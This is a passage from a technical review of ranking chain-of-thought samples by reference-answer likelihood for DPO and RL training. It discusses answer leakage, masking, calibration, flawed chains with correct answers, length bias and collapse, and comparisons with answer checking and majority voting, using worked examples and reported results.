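The simplest fix is to keep only questions where the scorer assigns the known answer a low likelihood without a reasoning chain. A weaker scorer, such as the half-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues tested, has the same effect because it can answer fewer questions on its own.

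A developer can also test for dependence by introducing an error into a chain and scoring it again. If the program changes "12 a week" to "18 a week" and 624 remains just as likely, the score does not depend on that step. This takes one more forward pass per chain. The test is imperfect, since 624 would also remain likely if the scorer corrected the error.

Another approach changes the model that writes the chains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes post-training that encourages a model to write chains that retain as much information as possible about its output. This training made ordinary models' behaviour on three safety benchmarks easier to predict from their chains. It could help if the chains leave out some of the model's reasoning. It would not make the score depend more on the chain, and a chain can reveal a lot about a wrong output.

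### Answer leakage

A chain can make the reference answer likely simply by stating it. Here are four possible chains for the letter problem, with invented scores:

| Chain | Probability of 624 |
|---|---|
| "James writes a lot of letters, so it must be 624." | 0.98 |
| "6 pages each time, 12 a week. 12 × 52 = 624." | 0.97 |
| "6 pages each time, 12 a week, for 52 weeks." | 0.72 |
| "6 pages each time, 12 a week. 12 × 52 = 614." | 0.03 |

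The bare assertion scores much higher than the derivation with an error in its last step. DPO would then make the assertion more likely and the whole derivation less likely, including its correct steps. An answer check would make the same choice, because one chain ends in 624 and the other in 614. Ranking by likelihood does additional harm when it compares the assertion with the complete derivation, because it prefers the assertion for scoring 0.01 higher, while an answer check returns a tie.

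This happens only when the model states the right answer without deriving it. That is rare for a question such as this one, unless the model solved the problem silently or saw the answer while writing, as in the procedure of Zhong and colleagues. In multiple-choice questions, it happens by luck. A chain that picks one of five options at random is right 20% of the time. If a model writes ten such chains, there is an 89% chance that at least one names the correct option, and that chain can outscore a chain with genuine reasoning after which the scorer gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7. Sampling more chains makes this systematic error worse.

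#### Leakage-adjusted measures

Researchers who evaluate written explanations met this problem before anyone ranked chains for training. One of their measures, leakage-adjusted simulatability, starts from how much an explanation helps an observer, usually another model, predict an answer. It then checks whether the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If so, the explanation leaks. The measure computes the average gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then takes the mean of the two:

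$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(G_{\text{leaking}} + G_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy by 40 points, while the other 10 raise it by 5. The plain average is 36.5 points, and the adjusted average, which gives the two groups equal weight, is 22.5. With this adjustment, a system can no longer score well just by giving the answer away in most of its explanations.

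This adjustment helps little with ranking because it applies to a set of explanations and gives no score for a single chain. A program could use the leakage test to pair leaking chains only with each other, but the test cannot distinguish an assertion from a proof. The complete derivation above also reveals 624 to an observer who has never seen the question. Wan and colleagues count this property, which they call sufficiency, in a chain's favour.

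#### Masking the answer

Hiding the answer in the chain before scoring is more useful. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. They masked every occurrence of the model's own answer in its chain, then recomputed that answer's probability. They measured how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one. On 3,900 questions where the chain mentioned the answer, masking the answer raised this measure from 0.14 to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

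To rank chains, a program would mask the reference answer instead. The assertion in the letter problem becomes "so it must be [mask]", and its score should fall to about the no-chain baseline. The complete derivation still contains 12 × 52, so its score should stay high. The derivation with the slip still contains 614 and keeps its low score unless the program also masks the chain's own result. Masking that result gives credit for the correct steps but overlooks the slip.

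Masking does not catch indirect hints, such as "half of 1,248" or a sentence that rules out every other option. It can also remove steps the scorer needs. If the reference answer were 6, the mask would hide the number of pages James writes each time. Welch and colleagues saw signs of this damage in visual maths problems, where masking random tokens made the ordering substantially worse.

### What the scorer's probabilities track

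The masking test was part of a broader study of models' confidence in their own answers. In one example, a model measures an object as 3 inches when the correct answer is 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the chain converges on it. Welch and colleagues call this implicit answer conditioning. Once a chain has settled on an answer, that answer is easy to predict from the text, whether or not it is correct.

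They compared Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason first, and a version trained to reason. They also measured agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that match the most common one. The table gives the same separation measure as before, which is negative when the ordering is worse than random.

| Dataset | Confidence, no chain | Confidence, prompted chain | Confidence, reasoning model | Agreement, no chain | Agreement, reasoning model |
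|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (pet breeds) | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| MathVista (visual maths) | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.77 |

On MathVista, the reasoning model answered 80.3% of questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the model that answered directly, but the reasoning model's confidence no longer distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Its confidence tended to be higher when a chain mentioned its answer more times, even among wrong answers. Longer chains tended to have lower confidence, so length was not the cause.

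These results do not carry over directly to ranking chains, because Welch and colleagues compared the model's own answers across different questions, while a ranking compares chains for one question using the same known answer. When those chains reach different conclusions, the scorer favors whichever conclusion each chain reached, so the ranking works much like a check of whether the chain reached the known answer.

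The finding matters more when chains reach the same conclusion. If two chains both end in 624, the one that repeats the number three times will probably score higher, even if its steps are worse. If all the chains end in wrong answers, the highest-scoring chain may be one that hedges and mentions 624 as a possibility. Both errors are systematic. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend the concern to reference answers and find that even right and wrong chains become harder to separate as they grow longer.

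Confidence may be more informative when it is measured throughout the chain. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks several measures of uncertainty over the course of a chain and finds that the shape of the resulting series strongly predicts whether the final answer is correct in maths and logic. The stage-by-stage gains in CoME use a similar idea. Two chains may end with the same score even though one makes 624 gradually more likely and the other makes its probability jump at an unsupported sentence.

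#### Calibration and the frozen scorer

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared how three ways of training Qwen3-4B on seven tasks affect calibration: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the online method GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised the AUC of the confidence scores from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable.

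Xie and colleagues attribute this to what each method optimises. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data. GRPO keeps adding probability to an output that is only slightly better than the alternatives, and DPO increases the ratio between chosen and rejected outputs regardless of their actual frequencies. For maths and open questions, however, the paper measures confidence as the probability of "Yes" when the model judges its own answer, which differs from the likelihood of the answer.

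The result is a reason to use a scorer that is frozen after supervised fine-tuning, as COALITION's is. If the current model does the scoring, any overconfidence from one round of DPO affects the labels for the next. Freezing a public chat model helps less, because most of these models have already been through reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning afterwards can restore calibration.

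Overconfidence does not always change a ranking. Sharpening all the probabilities in the same way preserves the order of the chains when there are two possible answers, but it can reverse the order when there are three or more. Suppose the scorer gives the correct option 0.50 after chain A and a single rival the other 0.50. After chain B, it gives the correct option 0.48 and each of two rivals 0.26, so chain A ranks higher. If training in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, the correct option stays at 0.50 after chain A but rises to 0.63 after chain B. A scorer sharpened in this way systematically favours chains that leave the competing answers with similar probabilities.

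The standard correction, temperature scaling, uses a single setting to make all of a model's probabilities flatter or sharper. Gao and colleagues point out that it cannot repair a ranking when there are two answers and may not when there are more. Their own method directly trains the model's distribution over the answer options after each sampled chain, using the Brier score. They tested four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The method ranked the models' errors better than GRPO followed by temperature scaling did. With the best cut-off, the models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the questions while keeping the error rate at 20%.

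Such a model is trained for a different purpose than scoring chains. The correct answer to a question does not depend on which chain the model wrote, so, as Gao and colleagues note, their objective reaches its maximum when the model gives the same, correct distribution after every chain. A scorer that achieved this would give all chains for a question the same score. Real training stops well short of that point, and some improvement in calibration may still help a ranking. But a scorer that reaches the right answer despite bad reasoning is worse at detecting bad reasoning.

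### Right answers from flawed chains

A chain can reach the correct answer through incorrect steps, as one of COALITION's revised salary calculations did. Answer options make this easier because, as Lanham and colleagues noticed, the model often picks the closest option when a chain's result isn't listed. In one of their problems, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of people own at least four. A chain that uses 25% instead of 24% gets 7.5%, and the nearest option is the correct 7.2%.

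Errors of this kind also occur outside arithmetic. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues give examples of chains that misdescribe an image but still answer the question correctly. In *TRACE*, Imani, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue that checking only final answers often hides errors in mathematical and scientific reasoning.

The share of flawed chains among those with correct answers depends on the difficulty of the questions and the format of the answers. Let $s$ be the share of all chains that are sound, and assume these always reach the correct answer. Let $g$ be the chance that a flawed chain reaches it too. The share of flawed chains among the correct ones is

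$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

If 40% of chains are sound and a flawed chain has a 1% chance of reaching the right number, only 1.5% of the chains with correct answers are flawed. If flawed chains instead guess at random among five options, that share is 23%, and with two options it is 43%. On harder five-option questions, where only 10% of chains are sound, 64% of the chains with correct answers are flawed. These cases are invented, but they show why the premise is much safer for maths problems with numerical answers than for multiple-choice questions.

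#### Testing a chain on follow-up questions

In *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024) look for flawed chains by using each one to answer more than one question. Their method, CREST, applies to multiple-choice questions. The model writes 16 chains for each question and derives an answer from each. Then, with the same chain in its prompt, it judges separately whether each of the original options is correct. If the letter problem had the options 312, 624 and 1,248, the model would answer three follow-up questions per chain. With a chain that supports 624 but leaves it unclear whether 1,248 is wrong, it might get two of them right.

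CREST first fine-tunes the model on chains that led to the correct original answer and to no more than a set number of errors on the follow-up questions. It then trains the model with DPO on a mixture of two kinds of preference pairs. In the first kind, the chosen chain led to the correct original answer and the rejected one did not. In the second, the chosen chain led to more correct follow-up answers than the rejected one, so these pairs can rank one chain above another even when both led to the correct original answer.

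Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B on ReClor, a set of logic questions from graduate admission exams, and on science and common-sense questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | ReClor, Llama | ARC-Challenge, Llama | CSQA, Llama | ReClor, Gemma | ARC-Challenge, Gemma | CSQA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answer-checked chains | 64.40 | 80.72 | 78.54 | 66.90 | 83.36 | 80.02 |
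| The same with the follow-up filter | 66.10 | 81.40 | 79.36 | 67.90 | 84.22 | 80.51 |
| Self-motivated Learning, which prefers right chains to wrong ones | 67.80 | 80.03 | 80.34 | 68.20 | 83.53 | 80.59 |
| Full CREST | 69.50 | 81.91 | 81.41 | 70.00 | 84.47 | 80.67 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone, without chains | 77.40 | 80.80 | 80.18 | 81.90 | 85.58 | 84.44 |

The follow-up filter improves every result, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The full method beats Self-motivated Learning by 0.1 to 1.9 points. These small but consistent gains suggest that some chains with correct answers are worth leaving out.

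The last row shows that on ReClor, models trained to give only the answer outperformed full CREST by 8 points with Llama and 12 with Gemma. The chains were evidently not a good way to reach the answer on this task, so selecting better ones could bring only limited gains.

CREST's follow-up questions also don't prevent answer leakage, because a chain that just says "624 is correct and the others are wrong" supplies the answer to all of them. Imani and colleagues instead ask about intermediate steps, such as how many pages James writes in a week. They report that consistent answers to these questions correlate with correct final answers and help locate the faulty step. A ranking program could add the log-likelihood of "12", the weekly page count, to that of "624". The derivation would then score much better on the extra question than the bare assertion. However, ordinary datasets don't include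 answers to intermediate questions, and answers supplied by a model may be wrong.

Human judgment cannot fully replace such tests. In COALITION, annotators' preferences matched the likelihood ranking about 81% of the time, but people do not choose chains by correctness alone. Li and colleagues found that plausibility, which they define as sounding right regardless of truth, was among the best predictors of human preferences, along with correctness and completeness. Annotators could therefore prefer a fluent chain with a hidden error, and the likelihood ranking could also place it higher.

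Lucky guesses and errors that cancel out mostly add noise, since they have little in common from one question to the next, but a shortcut that works on many training questions produces systematic error. In the letter problem, a chain can get 624 by multiplying all the numbers together, 3 × 2 × 2 × 52, without explaining what they mean. It would score as high as a sound chain and even get the intermediate answer of 12 right. The shortcut would fail if the problem were changed so that James takes two weeks off, which makes the correct answer 600. A chain that explains why he writes 12 pages a week would still help the scorer find that answer, while the multiplication rule would lead to 1,248.

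## Long chains, length bias and shrinking differences

A solution to the letter problem takes a few lines, but models trained to reason write much more. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote an average of 4,223 tokens per problem on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems. When chains are this long, a good one and a bad one may give the answer nearly the same likelihood, or the shorter one may score higher because of its length.

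### Scores that converge as chains grow

Kao and colleagues looked for the first problem in chains written by Qwen3-4B-Base. They took 128 questions from MMLU-Pro and 128 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and sampled eight responses of up to 1,536 tokens for each question. They plotted answer likelihood against chain length and found that the curves for chains ending in right and wrong answers moved closer together as chains grew longer. The eight likelihoods for a question also had lower variance when its chains were longer on average. They call this the posterior concentration phenomenon.

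The plots don't compare short and long chains for the same question, so question difficulty could also explain the pattern. Models tend to write more on hard questions, and when the model cannot solve a question, the correct answer may stay unlikely after every chain. Long chains would then have similar scores because they come from hard questions. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. During a training run, the questions with long, similarly scored chains were consistently those on which the model was less certain when it had to answer without reasoning.

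A fall in variance also matters less for ranking than it seems to. Likelihoods of 0.001 and 0.01 differ by only 0.009, but the second is ten times the first, a gap of 2.3 in log-likelihood, so a ranking would still separate these chains. The quality of the ranking depends on how often a right chain outscores a wrong one for the same question, and Kao and colleagues do not report how that changes with length.

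### The argument from sequence likelihoods

Kao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. The log-likelihood of the answer after a chain equals the log-likelihood of the chain and answer together, minus that of the chain alone:

$$\log p(a \mid x, z) = \log p(z, a \mid x) - \log p(z \mid x)$$

Both terms on the right involve long texts, and the likelihood of a long text is fairly predictable if the model wrote it. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that as the text grows, the average of $-\log p$ per token approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. Entropy is the expected value of $-\log p$ for the next token, so it is high where the model is unsure how to continue. Similarly, the average of many dice rolls settles near 3.5.

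From there, the argument has four steps:

1. Write the total $-\log p$ of a text of $n$ tokens as the entropy expected for that length, $H_n$, plus a residual for the particular text.
2. For an answer of $m$ tokens, subtracting one total from the other leaves $W_n = H_{n+m} - H_n$, the entropy expected in the $m$ tokens after a chain of length $n$. This depends on the chain's length but not its content.
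3. For two chains of similar length, $W_n$ is nearly the same. Kao and colleagues prove this for all but a vanishing share of lengths, provided that the average entropy per token eventually stops rising.
4. If the residuals of the two chains also become similar, so do their scores.

The condition in step 3 is plausible. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found that a model's text often becomes more predictable as it goes on, although inserting unexpected text could reverse the trend locally.

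Step 4 is much weaker. Let $\rho(z)$ be the combined residual, meaning the residual of the chain alone minus that of the chain with the answer. Substituting the definitions gives

$$\rho(z) = \log p(a \mid x, z) + W_n$$

so the residual is just the chain's score plus a number that depends on its length. To assume that the residuals converge is therefore almost to assume that the scores do. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established when the residuals converge.

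The theorem of Mudireddy and colleagues cannot fill this gap, because it concerns averages per token. In the letter problem, likelihoods of 0.72 and 0.02 differ by about 3.6 in logarithms. Over a 1,000-token chain, that is only 0.0036 per token, which barely changes the average, so the theorem is consistent with the same total difference at any chain length. The theorem also covers only text that the model generated, whereas the program inserts the reference answer, which may be very unlikely after a faulty chain. The case for convergence therefore rests on the experiment rather than the proof.

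### A remedy with mixed results

Kao and colleagues built a training method, RLCPR, to counter the problem in online reinforcement learning. The first of its two components drops some questions before the model works on them. It adds the words "In short, the answer is" to each question and measures the entropy of the next three tokens. It then randomly removes 20% of the questions with the lowest entropy, 45% of those in the middle and 70% of those with the highest.

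The second component is a length penalty. It applies only to questions where even the shortest chain is long and all the scores are close together. For each of these questions, the penalty is zero for the shortest chain and largest for the longest.

With Qwen3-4B-Base, the method averaged 58.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues. It did better on six, by 0.9 to 4.0 points. After 320 training steps, it had generated 0.75 billion tokens, compared with RLPR's 1.99 billion. But on GPQA-Diamond, one of the two datasets on which Kao and colleagues had demonstrated the phenomenon, its accuracy was 40.7%, below RLPR's 43.4%. Kao and colleagues suggest that favouring easier questions and shorter chains gave the model less practice on problems that need long reasoning. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the lower score could also be due to chance.

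They tested the components separately on three maths benchmarks:

| Version | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 78.9 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| Length penalty only | 79.5 | 59.7 | 15.0 |
| Question sampling only | 76.9 | 56.6 | 14.6 |
| Both | 82.9 | 64.5 | 16.3 |

The sampling lowers accuracy on two of the three benchmarks when used alone, but adding it to the length penalty brings a large gain. On MATH-500, the separate effects of the two methods add up to a loss of 1.4 points, while using them together gains 4.0. Kao and colleagues propose that the sampling removes some hard but useful questions, and that this helps only if the penalty restores a usable signal on the rest. They do not test that explanation. They also do not report repeated runs, so part of the gain could be due to variation between runs.

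Two further tests suggest that shortness is not good in itself. Applying the penalty to every question, rather than only to those with similar scores, lowered the TheoremQA score by 3.5 points. Applying it from the first step, instead of after step 160, lowered the score by 8.6 points.

### Whether short chains score higher

A systematic link between chain length and score would be worse for preference pairs than a loss of contrast, because more data would not average it out. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this link in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model before any training. They sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems per dataset and correlated chain length with the log-likelihood of the correct answer. Among chains for the same problem, longer ones tended to have lower scores, both for maths questions with short answers and for proofs.

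Pooling the chains for all the proofs gave a slightly positive correlation. Pooling can therefore hide a bias that exists within each problem, which matters because a preference pair always compares chains for the same problem.

The correlation on the maths questions disappeared when the raw likelihood replaced its logarithm. Since both put the chains in the same order, the result for logarithms doesn't establish that short chains win more comparisons. Suppose two short chains both have a likelihood of 0.10, and two long ones have 0.40 and 0.0001. The long chains have the higher average likelihood, 0.20 against 0.10, but the lower average log-likelihood, −5.1 against −2.3. Short and long chains each win two of the four comparisons between them, so a few long chains with very low likelihoods can produce the whole correlation.

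Yu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between response length and the mean token probability of the reference answer. It averaged −0.06 within questions, so length had little to do with which response ranked higher. Their responses came from a different model and their score was the mean, but a rank correlation is more relevant to building pairs because it depends only on order.

Some preference for short chains would also be justified. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that longer responses are more often wrong on six maths benchmarks, even when they finish well within the length limit. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern when they sampled 16 responses to each question and sorted them by length. For their 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was stable up to about the tenth-shortest response and then fell. They doubt that length causes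 the errors, since a model that is struggling with a question tries more approaches and checks its work more often. If they are right, a short chain may deserve its higher score, but training a model to write shorter chains will not necessarily reduce its errors.

### Chains that shrink during training

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also followed chain length through online training with the log-likelihood as the reward. The outcome depended on the type of answer. These are average lengths in tokens, including about five tokens of formatting:

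| Model and data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, proofs | 225.6 | 5.3 |
| Llama, general instructions | 134.2 | 14.2 |
| Qwen, general instructions | 83.7 | 16.7 |
| Llama, maths with short answers | 326.8 | 299.0 |
| Qwen, maths with short answers | 222.4 | 381.5 |

On maths problems with short answers, the chains became shorter early in training and then grew longer again, but on proofs and general instructions they shrank to almost nothing. In their survey, Yang and colleagues caution that gains from such rewards may partly come from shorter chains instead of better reasoning.

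One cause seems to be that the model had not yet learned to answer after a chain. Before training, it gave the reference answer a higher likelihood directly after the question than after its own reasoning, so it could improve its score fastest by writing less. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested this by first fine-tuning the model to give reference answers after its own chains, without training it on the chains. In later training with the proofs, the chains settled at 100 to 200 tokens. Penalising short chains, or holding the model closer to its starting point, also kept the chains long but made the reference answers less likely.

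They cannot fully explain the collapse. They suggest one possible reason is that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally while writing it, which makes a separate chain less useful. But the model in *Native Reasoning Models* still writes long chains after training on reference answers that average more than 400 tokens.

COALITION's scorer has some protection against this problem because it has already learned to answer after a chain. The comparison with the no-chain baseline also helps, but a nearly empty chain should score close to that baseline and could pass by a small margin.

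### Consequences for fixed preference pairs

Most of the training evidence here comes from online reinforcement learning, but Kao and colleagues and Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured score and length on chains from models they had not yet trained. A developer who samples chains from the same models to build preference pairs would get the same scores.

The bias towards short chains may have different effects in online training and with fixed pairs. In online training, a slight advantage for short chains makes the next batch shorter, and this can repeat over hundreds of steps. The training rule that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used also teaches the model to produce the reference answer directly, which further reduces its need for a chain. With fixed pairs and a frozen scorer, the bias enters once per round and the scorer does not adapt to the shorter chains. Kao and colleagues expect chains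 to become longer during training, but this cannot affect pairs that already exist.

DPO can still learn a great deal about length from a fixed set of pairs. Hong and colleagues selected questions that their model answered correctly all 16 times, then made the shortest response the chosen one and the longest the rejected one. With only about 800 of these pairs, ordinary DPO cut the average response on MATH-500 from 4,223 tokens to 2,823, while accuracy went from 92.2% to 92.0%. Because they built the pairs to differ in length, the result shows how readily DPO learns length, but not how strongly it would do so from pairs ranked by likelihood.

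The effect on accuracy is less certain than that result suggests. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning got worse when DPO trained on pairs with a short chosen chain. Hong and colleagues used only questions the model could already answer reliably, where it could probably write less without losing accuracy. A likelihood ranking would normally also include harder questions.

The DPO loss may add to the problem because it sums a response's gain over all its tokens. Lowering each token's log-probability by 0.01 reduces the gain by 1 for a 100-token chain and by 10 for a 1,000-token chain. If the rejected chains are usually longer, the model can reduce the loss considerably by making each token in long text slightly less likely.

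If scores do converge, noise also becomes a danger. Suppose wording differences unrelated to the reasoning shift each chain's log-likelihood at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the better chain has a true advantage of 2, the worse chain scores higher only 0.2% of the time, but if the advantage shrinks to 0.2, that rises to 39%. DPO treats both kinds of pair alike. GRPO has a similar weakness because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales small differences up to the size of large ones.

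### Matching lengths and discarding weak pairs

The most direct protection against length bias is to pair chains of similar length. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this when training a model to give accurate long answers. They sampled ten responses per question and scored each by the share of its factual claims that a web search supported. More accurate responses tended to be shorter because they left out doubtful statements, so without length matching, DPO would train the model to make all its answers much shorter.

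They therefore accepted a pair only if

$$\left| 1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r} \right| \le 0.1$$

where $l_c$ and $l_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. If the rejected response has 1,000 tokens, the chosen one must have between 900 and 1,100. The scores also had to differ by more than 0.1. From the pairs that met both conditions, they took the one with the widest score gap, and they dropped the question if there was none. About 4,000 questions yielded 3,700 pairs, so with ten samples the conditions cost little data. With only two chains per question, as in a COALITION pair, they would cost far more.

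After this training, 67.8% of the model's claims were supported, up from 45.0% for the original model. The number of supported claims per answer also rose slightly, from 23.5 to 25.7, so the gain did not come simply from making fewer claims. But a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, so matching lengths did not prevent a loss of quality in other respects. Chen and colleagues give no results for DPO without the length condition, so the separate effect of that condition is unknown.

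A 10% tolerance does not remove the bias entirely. If the chosen chain is 8% shorter in nearly every pair, each pair passes, but the set as a whole still favours shorter chains. A developer can check for this by comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected chains, and can correct it by making the longer chain the winner in about half the pairs. Changing the score instead is riskier. *NOVER*'s length divisor, for example, favours long chains. None of these measures restores lost contrast between the scores.

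A minimum score gap helps with that problem, but the threshold has to rise with the number of chains. If eight chains are equally good and wording alone shifts their log-likelihoods with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest and lowest still differ by about 1.4 on average. Most of these pairs would pass a minimum gap of 1. A developer could estimate a scorer's noise by rewording some chains without changing their steps and scoring them again. The 0.1 threshold that Chen and colleagues used applies to a share of supported claims and is not meaningful for log-likelihoods.

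Yu and colleagues instead discard whole questions whose scores vary little. Their threshold is half the running average of the standard deviation within groups, so it adjusts as training proceeds. Without this filter, accuracy fell by 2.9 points on TheoremQA and 1.4 on Minerva. Kao and colleagues object that the program has already generated and scored every chain by the time it discards a group. This waste is smaller for fixed pairs, because the program generates the chains once per round. For fixed pairs, the choice of scale matters more. A filter on raw likelihoods would discard a hard question whose chains score 0.001 and 0.01, while a filter on log-likelihoods would keep it.

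## Compared with checking the final answer and with majority voting

Ranking by answer likelihood needs filters of this kind because two chains' scores can differ by a trivial amount. Answer checking and majority voting avoid this problem because they use only each chain's final answer, so two chains with the same answer tie.

### Eight chains for one question

A bus carries 45 passengers. At a stop, 20 get off and 10 get on. The task is to find how many are now on the bus, and the reference answer is 35. Suppose a model writes eight chains, three ending in 35 and five in 25. The likelihoods below are invented. In practice, the program would compute each one just before the chain's final answer.

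| Chain | Reasoning | Its own answer | Likelihood of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 − 20 = 25 stay on, and 10 more make 35 | 35 | 0.98 |
| B | Sets up 45 − 20 + 10 | 35 | 0.90 |
| C | States 35 without any working | 35 | 0.96 |
| D | Notes that 25 stay on and that 10 get on | 25 | 0.60 |
| E | Overlooks the 10 who get on | 25 | 0.03 |
| F | The same mistake as E | 25 | 0.02 |
| G | The same mistake as E | 25 | 0.02 |
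| H | The same mistake as E | 25 | 0.01 |

The three rules build different pairs from these chains:

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | A, B or C | Any of D to H |
| Majority voting | Any of D to H | A, B or C |
| Answer likelihood, best against worst | A | H |

Majority voting reverses every pair because the wrong answer, 25, wins by five votes to three. The answer check orders the pairs correctly, but it ranks D, which mentions the passengers who got on, no higher than the four chains that leave them out. The likelihood ranking separates D from those four.

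If all eight chains ended in the right answer, 35, neither an answer check nor voting could form a pair, because no chain would have a worse answer than another. The same is true if all eight ended in 25, which is wrong. If seven ended in 25 and one in 30, also wrong, the answer check would still have no right chain to choose, but voting would favor 25 by seven to one. A likelihood ranking orders the chains in all these cases, though when every chain is right, the differences may be as small as the 0.02 between A and C.

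Questions without a usable pair are common. If a model solves a question with probability $q$, the chance that eight independent chains are all right or all wrong is $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. That is under 1% when $q$ is 0.5, but 43% when it is 0.9 and 66% when it is 0.05. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the maths questions in each batch of one training run for this reason.

Both rules also need a tie-breaker, usually a random draw, to choose which chain goes into the pair. Under voting, the five chains ending in 25 tie with five votes each. With an answer check, a random draw would pick the bare assertion, C, a third of the time. Answer likelihood could break these ties, but without a reference answer the program would have to use the likelihood of the winning answer, 25. It would then probably rank D last among the five, since D supports 25 least.

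### Training on answer-checked pairs

Pang and colleagues established the basic method in 2024 with iterative reasoning preference optimization. In each round, the current model generates thirty chains per question, and a program sorts them into right and wrong lists. The program forms ten pairs by taking the next chain from each list, returning to the start of a list when it runs out, so when right chains are rare, each appears in several pairs. The model trains on these pairs with DPO plus a term that rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The updated model then generates new chains for the next round.

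On GSM8K, they also added the dataset's written solution to the correct chains, so a question could still provide pairs even if all thirty attempts failed. This works only when the dataset includes written reasoning. CoME used a similar substitute when all its chains were wrong, and its accuracy fell.

The starting model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, solved 55.6% of the GSM8K test problems. Accuracy rose to 73.1% after one round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% after the next three. Fine-tuning on the dataset's written solutions reached only 63.5%, and fine-tuning on the chosen chains without the rejected ones reached 65.2%. New chains from the updated model helped more than additional pairs. Doubling the pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round.

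Without the extra term, one round of DPO on the same pairs reached 61.8% instead of 73.1%, and the chosen chains became less likely during training. Lanchantin and colleagues later tried the same term with regularly refreshed pairs and saw no benefit. They point out that the probability of their chosen chains did not fall much even without it.

Their main experiment varied how often the model that writes the chains receives the latest weights: never in offline DPO, every 10 or 100 training steps in semi-online DPO, and every step in online DPO. All versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an answer check that accepts equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 0.5.

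| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Updating the chain-writing model every 100 steps was enough to match fully online training. A developer who instead generates all the pairs once may lose about five points on MATH-500, however well the labelling rule ranks the chains.

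Lanchantin and colleagues also paired every correct chain with every incorrect one, instead of drawing one of each at random, and accuracy hardly changed. Using more answer-checked pairs therefore does not seem to help, but they did not test whether picking the best correct chain would.

### The answer likelihood as an average answer check

An answer check scores one answer sampled after the chain. Chain D happened to end in 25, but the known answer, 35, had a likelihood of 0.60, so the chain would have ended in 35 in about six out of ten attempts. If an exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the check's expected score after a chain equals the answer likelihood. Training on the likelihood therefore has the same objective as training on an exact-match check, but doesn't require sampling an answer. VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu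 and colleagues, 2025), is based on this relationship.

It also removes a source of noise. Zhou and colleagues prove that the training gradient estimated from one chain has a variance no greater than the one estimated from a chain and a sampled answer. The reason is easiest to see in the reward itself. Writing $p$ for the answer likelihood, the variance of the check's result is

$$\text{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]$$

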